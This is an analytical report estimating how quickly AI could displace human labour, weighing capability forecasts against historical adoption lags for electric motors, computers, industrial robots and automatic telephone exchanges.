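# How fast could AI replace human labour? Estimating the physical and institutional limits

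## What displacement within weeks would mean

Displacement is the loss of paid work to machines, whether people lose their jobs, lose some of their hours, or are not hired in the first place. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the speed of displacement a practical question. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the workers in whole occupations soon after it can do the work. Others, who also expect AI to transform the economy, think the change will take decades.

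This gap is partly real disagreement and partly the result of people predicting the dates of different events. Capability here means what an AI system or a robot can do in a trial, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Readers often mistake a forecast of capability for a forecast of displacement.

The fastest prediction is that workers will lose their jobs within weeks or months of AI becoming able to do them. It usually starts from a capability forecast, such as the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and adds the point from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends. The claim that workers would then lose their jobs this quickly needs its own evidence.

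A second group considers timescales of a few years. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that slow adoption would delay an economy run on machine labour but not prevent it. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work through an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but they attach no probability to it.

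Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect displacement to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that new methods, new products and their adoption each advance at their own pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but allowed that recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) could break the pattern. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the dispute from Second Thoughts, summarises the slow view as two claims, that no fast path leads to AI general enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and that people will choose to keep humans in the loop even when removing them is tempting.

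### Three clocks

Three separate clocks run between an AI system in a laboratory and a lost job.

The capability clock measures the time until AI can do an occupation's work in a trial, to a standard an employer would accept. Each occupation has its own clock, so AI may handle routine translation years before it can run a building site.

The capacity clock measures the time until enough machinery exists. Capacity is how much of the work the existing chips, power or robots could do at one time. It can grow faster for office work than for factory work, because software can be copied but robots have to be built. Forethought expects that industry will need years to produce millions of humanoids (general-purpose robots of roughly human form), even after someone develops a perfect one.

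The handover clock measures the time until employers give the work to machines. They may first have to rewrite contracts, satisfy a regulator, establish who pays when something goes wrong, or learn what tasks their staff do.

The adoption lag is the time between a technology working and people using it for most of the work it suits. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through firms and households. It often follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as few non-users remain.

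The model by Korinek and colleagues separates what AI can do from how much people use it and whether it replaces them. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks on which people use it. Korinek and colleagues estimate these shares at 14 and 10 percent for mid-2026, so AI performs about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. In their extreme scenario for 2030, the shares are 50 and 60 percent, which gives 30 percent. Because a worker who uses AI still has a job, the model also includes the share of uses in which machines take over completely. That share is 90 percent in the extreme scenario, so machines take over 27 percent of all work. In the middle scenario, called "substantial", they take over 9 percent of all work.

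Nine percent of all work is about 14 percent of cognitive work, but employment in cognitive occupations falls by only 4 percent in the middle scenario. This is because some new tasks appear and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, many of which are also cognitive. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than 20 percent and unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). "AI can do half of all tasks" therefore does not mean that half of all workers will lose their jobs, since estimating job losses from the share of tasks takes two multiplications and an adjustment.

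### When the capability clock might run out

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has put dates on the first clock. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the world's best human team without AI. All the authors think it will likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.
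- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** This is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. The authors give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

The first definition mentions dismissal, but it describes what a company would prefer if it had to choose, not whether the company will dismiss anyone.

The main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. They then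 extrapolated several trends, most of which put the arrival of the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date moved earlier, to February 2027. They say that they published in a hurry and that errors are possible but very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

These dates have moved considerably. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The dates then jumped in November. The group's record also suggests that its forecasts should be discounted somewhat. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run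 at roughly 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is right, but still puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also lists the time until AI has some capability separately from the time until it has an impact in the physical world.

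Late 2027 is therefore an early but credible date for AI that can do most screen work at expert level. AI could reach that level sooner in narrower occupations. If that date is right, we will know by the spring of 2028 what happens in the weeks after AI reaches this level.

### The test for "within weeks"

AI could displace all of a firm's workers in an occupation within weeks while displacing few of that occupation's workers nationally. Suppose an occupation employs one million people, 50 at each of 20,000 employers. If 100 of those employers buy an AI system and dismiss all 50 people in the same week, displacement is complete at those firms, and 5,000 people, or 0.5% of the occupation, have lost their jobs.

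For AI to displace an occupation within weeks, thousands of managers with different contracts, budgets and appetites for risk would have to replace their workers at nearly the same time. For it to displace a country's workforce that fast, this would have to happen in most occupations at once, including those that involve manual work. Worldwide displacement would also have to include economies with lower wages, weaker power grids and different laws.

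From here on, this report counts an occupation as displaced within weeks if **more than half of its paid hours in a large economy disappear within about three months of machines becoming able to do the work**. Paid hours are a better measure than jobs because employers can cut shifts or let contracts lapse without dismissing anyone. The economy has to be on the scale of the United States so that one unusual employer cannot decide the result. Three months is a generous reading of "weeks", but it is long enough for the change to show up in ordinary labour statistics. The hours must also disappear because machines took over the work, not because of a recession in the same quarter.

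We count the weeks from when AI can first do most of the occupation's work in a trial. If we counted from a later point, such as when a cheap, approved product goes on sale, we would find fast displacement much more easily, because most of the delay would already be over.

A hiring freeze alone could not meet this test, because ordinary turnover is far too slow. In the calibration by Korinek and colleagues, 0.63 percent of workers in cognitive occupations quit and look for other work in a normal month. An employer who replaced none of them would be about 2 percent smaller after three months. Real attrition is higher, since that rate excludes people who retire or move straight to another job. But to lose half its workers in three months, an occupation would have to lose about a fifth of those remaining each month, some thirty times the calibrated rate. That would require mass dismissals, or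 the equivalent cancellation of contracts, at most employers at once.

In the same paper's extreme scenario, the share of suitable work on which people use AI rises along an S-curve from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 60 percent at the start of 2030, passing 50 percent after almost three years. Rising from 10 to 50 percent in three months would require a curve about twelve times as steep. The curve is an average over many kinds of work, and a single occupation could move much faster, but displacement within weeks would be far faster than a scenario that economists already label extreme.

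### Screen work and physical work

Chips and power limit how much screen work AI can do, while motors, factories and floor space limit how much physical work it can do, so an estimate has to treat the two separately. Screen work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer; physical work needs a body or a machine at the place where it happens. *Agents, robots, and us*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, draws a similar distinction, using "agents" for machines that automate non-physical work and "robots" for those that automate physical work. Below, "agent" refers more narrowly to an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own.

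The size of each side depends on what one counts. The strictest count was made during the pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified every US occupation by whether people could do it entirely from home. They found that 37 percent of jobs qualified, and that these jobs pay 46 percent of wages. They regard 37 percent as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*.

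Newer measures give larger shares because they count parts of jobs, or whole groups of occupations. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) examined which job tasks an AI system could practise in a simulated digital setting. Based on ratings from a Google language model, 43.9 percent of tasks were ruled out at the first step because they need a body, including every task done by dishwashers and stonemasons. Korinek and colleagues place 62.4 percent of US workers in cognitive occupations, but their list includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, who do much of their work in person. McKinsey classes about two-thirds of US working hours as non-physical, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). That category is wider than screen work because it includes tasks such as comforting a patient or keeping order in a classroom.

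| Measure | What it counts (US) | Share on the non-physical side |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people can do entirely at home | 37% |
| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* | Tasks that do not need a body | 56% |
| Korinek and colleagues | Workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations | 62% |
| McKinsey, reported by Robotics and Automation News | Hours of non-physical work | about 67% |

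Together, the first and third rows suggest that about 37 percent of US jobs are entirely screen work, roughly 25 percent mix screen work with work in person, and the remaining 38 percent are mainly physical. The two studies used different years and methods, so these shares could easily be off by several percentage points.

If AI took over every pure screen job in the United States overnight and nothing else, about 63 percent of jobs would remain. For the country to lose half its employment without robots, AI would have to take over about 80 percent of the work in all cognitive occupations, including nursing and teaching. Dingel and Neiman applied their method to 85 other economies and found that poorer countries have smaller shares of jobs that people can do at home, so AI without robots would displace an even smaller share of jobs worldwide. Displacement within weeks may be possible for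 particular screen occupations at most, and displacing all jobs would also require robots.

Many published estimates don't fully account for robots doing physical work. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) points out that measures of exposure to language models exclude most physical tasks by design, and the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues make no allowance for rapid advances in robotics. A plumber's low exposure score reflects what the researchers set out to measure, so it is weak evidence that a good robot couldn't do the plumber's work.

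### Doubling time and the order of the estimate

Much of what follows turns on how fast a stock of machines can grow, and doubling time is the usual way to express it: how long a growing quantity takes to double. Suppose 1,000 robots of a new type exist and a million would be enough for some job. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so ten are needed. With a doubling time of one year, the million arrives after ten years. With six years, which is how long Forethought gives for the most recent doubling of the world's robots, it takes sixty. To get there in three months, the stock would have to double every nine days. In general,

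time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting stock).

Steady doubling also looks unimpressive until near the end. Five doublings before the total reaches a million, there are only about 31,000 robots, or 3 percent of the target. A small number today therefore does not mean that a large number is far off, because the wait also depends on the doubling time.

Judging a claim of fast displacement then takes these steps, in this order:

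1. Find the ordinary speed. Electrification, computers and industrial robots give a range of adoption lags, and a forecast far outside that range needs a reason.
2. Look for exceptions. Some employers have replaced workers within weeks, and the conditions that let them do so may or may not hold for a whole occupation.
3. Work out the capacity for screen work in agent-hours. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, which may yield more or less than an hour of human work. Chips and electricity set the total.
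4. Do the same for physical work, from the number of robots that factories can build each year.
5. Ask how far robots that build robots would raise that number. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, show what such growth would consume.
6. Compare costs. The payback time is how long a machine must work before the wages it saves cover its price, and an employer with a long payback time has little reason to hurry.
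7. Add the time that licences, safety approval and liability take in the occupation concerned.
8. Add the time that organisations need to hand work over, leaving out whatever they can do while they wait for regulators or machines.
9. Find the binding limit, the one that sets the pace at a given moment, so that easing any other changes little. It may be chips in one year and law in the next, and it will often differ between screen work and physical work.
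10. Choose signals that would reveal an error early, such as a sudden fall in paid hours across many employers in one occupation.

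## What electrification, computers and industrial robots say about speed

Electric motors, computers and industrial robots all worked well years before most employers used them. Those delays give a base rate, or first guess, for how long AI adoption could take. The most useful measure is the time from a technology's first commercial use to half its eventual use, because the last users can take decades to adopt it and would distort a measure of the time to full adoption.

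### Electric motors and the factories around them

Before electricity, one large steam engine or water wheel usually powered a factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how it turned metal shafts that ran below the ceiling along each floor, while leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. If a shaft broke, work could stop across the whole factory.

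A manufacturer probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives horsepower figures for the decades that followed:

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machines | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) |
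|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 4.6 |
| 1899 | 5% | 8.0 |
| 1909 | 25% | 12.0 |
| 1919 | 53% | 11.5 |
| 1929 | 78% | 6.9 |
| 1939 | 86% | 4.2 |

If 86 percent was roughly the ceiling, motors were halfway there at 43 percent. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, which uses a slightly different base, puts the motor share at 39 percent in 1914. Motors therefore reached the halfway point in about 1915 or 1916, 32 or 33 years after the first factory motor. Reaching 5 percent took half of that time. Even at its fastest, the share rose by only about three percentage points a year. The test for displacement within weeks requires a machine to take over half of its work in three months, which is more than sixty times that peak rate.

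A new machine can do most of the new work for years before it takes over any existing work. The steam column shows that steam power in factories more than doubled between 1889 and 1909, even as motors took a growing share, because industry as a whole was expanding. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* recounts that the number of draft horses at first rose with the railways, which carried goods over long distances but not the last few miles to farms and houses.

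Electrification took so long partly because the early changes saved factories little money. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way. The swap was easy, but fuel or electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a factory's output. From the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, so that they could shut down one workshop without stopping the rest. They typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal, which was still a small saving relative to total costs.

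The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 to 30 percent more with the same machines, floor space and workers. But separate motors needed five to seven times the total motor capacity of group drive, in which several machines shared a motor, because each had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Much of the benefit also depended on a new layout or a new building. One engineer was still defending group drive in 1926, and a Maine shoe factory kept its long shafts until 1962.

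Engineers understood the best way to use motors about twenty years before the gains showed up nationally. Devine puts growth in manufacturing output per hour at 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent after. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of motors on individual machines. David also explained that owners waited because their old plants were already paid for and still made money. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* cites David's finding that only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central generating stations opened.

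Electrification had a smaller effect on paid work than on productivity. According to Devine's figures, output per hour rose by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929, enough to make the same goods with 42 percent fewer hours. But total hours fell by only about 5 percent, because people bought more goods and factories made 64 percent more of them. Management methods and other things also changed in the 1920s, so electrification was not the only cause of these changes.

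### Computers, from two starting dates

The lag for computers depends heavily on the starting date. The first American computer sold commercially, the UNIVAC, went to the Census Bureau in 1951. Ready-built personal computers such as the Apple II arrived in 1977. In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998) found that 25 percent of US workers used a computer at work in 1984, 37 percent in 1989 and 47 percent in 1993. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the figure for 2003 at about 56 percent.

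If the ceiling is 56 percent, computers reached half of their eventual use in about 1985. If it is nearer 80 percent, they did so in about 1990. Those dates are 34 to 39 years after the first UNIVAC but only 8 to 13 years after the first ready-built PCs, such as the Apple II. The longer lag includes the time engineers needed to turn a room-sized machine into one that an office could put on every desk. A forecast by analogy therefore shifts by about a quarter of a century depending on whether today's AI agents are closer to the UNIVAC or to the Apple II. They look like the Apple II in price and ease of use, but whether they do in reliability varies from job to job.

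The productivity gains from computers again came late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by close to 3 percent until about 2004. The acceleration came 18 years after the first ready-built PCs. IMF (2025) explains the delays for steam, electricity and computing in the same way, saying that employers had to reorganise to get the full benefits. Steam moved workers into factories, electricity changed production lines, and computing changed how firms ran their administration. IMF (2025) also reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts' finding that steam's gains came only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's engines went on sale. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2002) points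 out that computing was quick by comparison.

### Industrial robots, still spreading after sixty years

General Motors put the first industrial robot, a Unimate, to work at a plant in New Jersey in 1961. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts about 3,000 robots in the world's factories in 1973, 66,000 in 1983, 800,000 in 2003 and 4.66 million at the end of 2024. The stock doubled roughly every two years from 1973 to 1983, when there were few robots, and roughly every eight years from 2003 to 2024. Yearly installations have barely changed since 2021. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2022.

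In a large US government survey covering 2016 to 2018, about 2 percent of firms used robots, but those firms employed about 16 percent of workers (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, *Automation and the Workforce*, 2022). Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier found robots in 1.55 percent of German plants in 2018. The number of robots is still growing, so nobody can yet date the point at which it reaches half its eventual level. That point cannot be earlier than about 2018, when the world had half as many robots as in 2024, so the lag to the halfway point is at least 57 years.

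The 57 years should not go straight into a forecast about AI. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great cost. That effort was worthwhile for a robot that welds the same seam on every car, but finding a differently shaped part in a bin often did not justify it or was beyond the robot altogether. Robots have therefore spread slowly partly because they could not yet do most physical work, and much of the 57 years belongs to the capability clock rather than the handover clock.

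| Technology | First commercial use | Half of eventual use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 1883 | about 1915–16 | 32–33 |
| Computers at work in the US, counted from UNIVAC | 1951 | about 1985–90 | 34–39 |
| Computers at work in the US, counted from ready-built PCs | 1977 | about 1985–90 | 8–13 |
| Industrial robots worldwide | 1961 | 2018 at the earliest | at least 57 |

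### Whether the lags are getting shorter

Three technologies are a small sample, and all three are famous partly because people argue about how slow they were. The broadest measurement comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, with estimates from this line of research running from more than a century for steamships to around 15 years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet.

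Unlike the lags in the table, these run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so a country can have a short lag while hardly anyone there uses the technology. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. The shorter lags are therefore good evidence that AI will reach most countries quickly, but weaker evidence that it will quickly do most of the work it suits. Arrival times have fallen from a century to under a decade, and they would have to fall much further to reach weeks.

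Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people have adopted successive technologies more quickly, and AI faster than most. Narayanan and Kapoor are not convinced that diffusion has sped up at all. The two sides differ most in how they interpret the same numbers on generative AI.

### Generative AI at the age of the early PC

Generative AI has gained users much faster than the internet or PCs did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports a survey in which about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT launched. The comparable figures were 20 percent for the internet after two years and 20 percent for PCs after three. By May 2026, the share using generative AI was 62 percent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

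AI's lead over the PC is less clear when adoption is measured by hours of use. According to Second Thoughts, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of those adults used AI so rarely in 2024 that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Someone who bought a PC in 1984 had spent a lot of money on it and presumably used it often, whereas a chatbot is free to try. They think AI could even be spreading more slowly than the PC did, measured by use. That is possible, but nobody can confirm it because no comparable figure exists for PC hours in the mid-1980s. AI's lead in users has not yet become a lead of similar size in work done. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI performs about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, even though well over half of adults use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one business function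 around the start of 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they point out that the chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. The chart also stops after two months, and ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 to 200 million users. They write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day without many of them using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day.

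### The argument that AI will follow the pattern

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages, and Narayanan's slides on their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute list what slows each one. Researchers invent new methods, but tend to crowd around whichever approach is popular. Companies turn methods into products, which must work reliably, not just most of the time. Early users then have to learn what the product is good for and when it is safe. Finally, organisations, laws and social norms adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor use factory electrification as their model for this last stage.

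The stages also feed back into one another. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because their developers could learn some things only on real roads, and could put more cars on the road only as the cars became safer. If most jobs resemble driving more than chess, each round of improvement has to wait for a round of adoption, and faster laboratory research would speed up only part of the process.

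There is direct evidence of delay in consequential decisions. A review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool, which the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

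The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* dismisses these examples as outdated, because a hospital in the 2010s had to buy a specialised system, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas doctors can now just open ChatGPT. The article cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The figures are too far apart to describe the same behaviour, probably because the surveys differed in who answered and what they asked. Informal use can spread quickly because nobody has to give up any work, so the gap matters less for displacement than it seems.

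On self-driving, the AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, sometimes with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The slow cycle of driving on roads and improving the software therefore reflects how much data current systems need, and later ones may need far less. This is a fair objection to treating two decades as a fixed timescale. But it concerns how fast AI learns a job (the capability clock), and does not show that an employer or a regulator would accept the result without a long record of safe driving.

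### Which delays AI could avoid

Three replies attack the analogy with motors and computers more directly.

The simplest reply is that AI runs on equipment employers already own. Factory owners who wanted motors often had to build a power station as well. By Atack and Bateman's figures, about 70 percent of factory motor capacity in 1904 ran on electricity generated on site, and purchased power overtook it only between 1914 and 1919. An office worker already has the computer and internet connection that an agent needs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new abilities now reach users instantly, and say this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They may be understating the effect for screen work, where buying and installing hardware accounted for much of the PC's slow start. The reply doesn't apply to physical work, because few workplaces have idle robots. It also depends on data centres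 having enough chips to run all the agents employers would want.

The second reply is that AI can help to install itself. Earlier machines forced employers to redesign jobs around them, but a capable enough system might, as Second Thoughts puts the case, adapt itself to the job. Early hints point both ways. When OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose automatically between its fast model and its slower reasoning models, use of the reasoning models rose sharply, so the delay in using them had been partly due to a badly designed menu and not just to users' slowness to learn. Yet OpenAI also sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit AI into their operations, which suggests that installation still takes scarce human labour. An AI that could do those engineers' work would remove that shortage. It could also have drawn up the new factory layouts of the 1910s in an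 afternoon, but people would still have had to pay for the buildings and construct them. The AI Futures Project concedes that adoption faces more barriers where it requires robots and refitted factories.

Other delays have little to do with planning ability. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious. The people who would have to change have not reached agreement, and more intelligence would not obviously help with that.

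Binder makes the third reply, that AI workers will arrive more like skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A firm that hires an experienced bookkeeper can hand over the accounts and let the bookkeeper work out the rest, without rebuilding the office. If AI reaches that standard, the history of machines that needed new workplaces is a poor guide to its speed, and the right comparison is how quickly firms take on staff or contractors.

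David's two reasons for the delay in electrification apply less strongly to AI, which strengthens this reply. First, replacing a steam engine with a motor saved little on its own, because driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of the cost of production. Owners had to wait for the factory redesign to make the change worthwhile. Replacing a worker with an agent could save most of a salary even if nothing else changed, so employers have a reason to do it before anyone has worked out how best to reorganise the firm. Second, factory owners had already paid for their steam engines, so keeping them was cheap, whereas employers have to pay workers every month.

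Much of the historical evidence still applies despite this reply. New employees need access to systems, someone to answer for their mistakes, and time to learn how the place works, and firms rarely replace half of their staff at once even when good candidates are plentiful. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the gap between capability and reliability prevents an AI system from passing for a skilled employee in every respect, and Binder's comparison depends on that gap closing. Binder also calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error next to the uncertainty over whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for someone asking whether the economy will be transformed, but the length of diffusion determines whether workers will have weeks or years to adjust.

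The AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive adopters, not cautious hospitals and government archives, will set the pace. This is largely right for its own scenario, in which the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armies. But an occupation loses half of its paid hours only when its ordinary employers change or lose their customers to firms that have. Even when that competition is fierce, it usually takes years. Factories designed around electricity existed in the 1890s, but their rivals went on using steam for decades. Software firms can win customers faster than a bolt factory could because they don't have to build a new plant for each increase in sales, so this delay should shrink most in screen work.

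Together, these replies make the PC's 8 to 13 years a better starting point for screen work than the motor's 33, and they give reasons to go lower. They do not support a figure anywhere near three months, which would be more than thirty times faster than even the 8-year figure. For physical work, the longer lags remain the better guide until robots can be fitted into existing workplaces as easily as software, and even then someone has to make the robots. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, warns that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The curve for motors also looked flat in 1899, so a slow start would not show that AI's effects will stay slow.

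### The lag of a technology and the lag of a job

All the figures so far describe whole technologies, which can spread slowly even if every job they touch changes fast. Suppose thirty occupations switch to machines one after another, each taking a year. The technology would take fifteen years to reach half of its eventual use, but a worker in any one of those occupations would see the job go within a year.

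Real technologies follow a somewhat similar pattern, reaching some kinds of work much earlier than others. By 1889 more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in US factories was in printing and publishing, where clean, steady power mattered most, while motors supplied less than 1 percent of factory power overall. Robots are an even clearer case. In 1969, eight years after the first Unimate, General Motors installed robots to weld car bodies at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio. According to the International Federation of Robotics, machines then did more than 90 percent of the body welding there, compared with 20 to 40 percent at traditional plants. Applying the robots' general lag of at least 57 years to Lordstown would have wrongly suggested that the welders' jobs were safe until about 2018.

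Generalising from one workplace to the whole economy is just as easy a mistake. Lordstown was one plant, and its welding line did not show that most manufacturing work was about to be automated. Telephone operators could lose their work overnight when their exchange converted to automatic switching, but the United States took decades to convert all of its exchanges. The long lags are therefore the right base rate for claims about a country's whole workforce, while a claim about one occupation should be compared with other single occupations, preferably ones in which the machine fitted into the existing workplace.

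## Cases in which workers were replaced within weeks

American telephone operators and London newspaper printers lost work within a day or two of a changeover, and in the spring of 2020 office workers switched to working from home in about three weeks. How much had to be in place before each change matters most for a forecast.

### A city's operators, replaced at midnight

In 1920 an operator still connected most American telephone calls by plugging a wire into a switchboard. An automatic exchange did this with electrical switches controlled by a dial on the caller's telephone. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) describes how a city changed over. Technicians cut the wires to the switchboards and connected the wires to the new equipment, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when few people were calling. The change took a few minutes, and from then on customers dialled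 their own local calls.

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross measured how the changeovers affected jobs. They dated them from 26,000 newspaper pages and the records of AT&T, which ran most of the network, and matched them to the US censuses of 1910 to 1940. They concentrated on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people, which normally converted all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had done so. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent compared with cities that had not yet converted, and the drop appeared in the first two years after the changeover. The number of operators of all ages fell by nearly half. It did not fall further because telephone companies still needed people for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

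A census taken every ten years cannot show how many women lost their jobs on the night of the changeover, and the number of permanent staff who did was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, and according to AT&T memos, operator turnover was as high as 40 percent a year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent operators two years ahead would have lost 64 percent of them before the changeover. In the final months, exchanges also used temporary workers, whose jobs would end with the old switchboards. The work disappeared overnight, but part of the loss fell on these temporary workers and on young women who were never hired.

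Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website because women often changed their names when they married. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Younger women who entered the labour market later were about as likely to find work as before, because secretarial and restaurant jobs grew. However, employment fell in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

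The country as a whole switched to dial telephones far more slowly. Almon Strowger invented automatic switching in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the company closed its last manual exchange in 1978. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939. The telephone industry employed more operators in 1930 than in any other census year from 1910 to 1940, even though conversions had been under way for eleven years.

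Some of this delay occurred because the technology was not yet good enough. In AT&T's early trials, automatic equipment saved little money and gave no better service than operators did, and the company's engineers first recommended it in 1917, for large cities. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of customers, so manual switching became unmanageable in big cities long before it did in small towns, where automatic equipment saved much less.

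The rest of the delay came from how much else depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped confused callers. Customers in large cities asked for exchanges by name, and they could not dial those names until AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial. Each conversion to dialling also needed new telephones, directories and wiring, a regulator's consent to new prices, and sometimes a new building.

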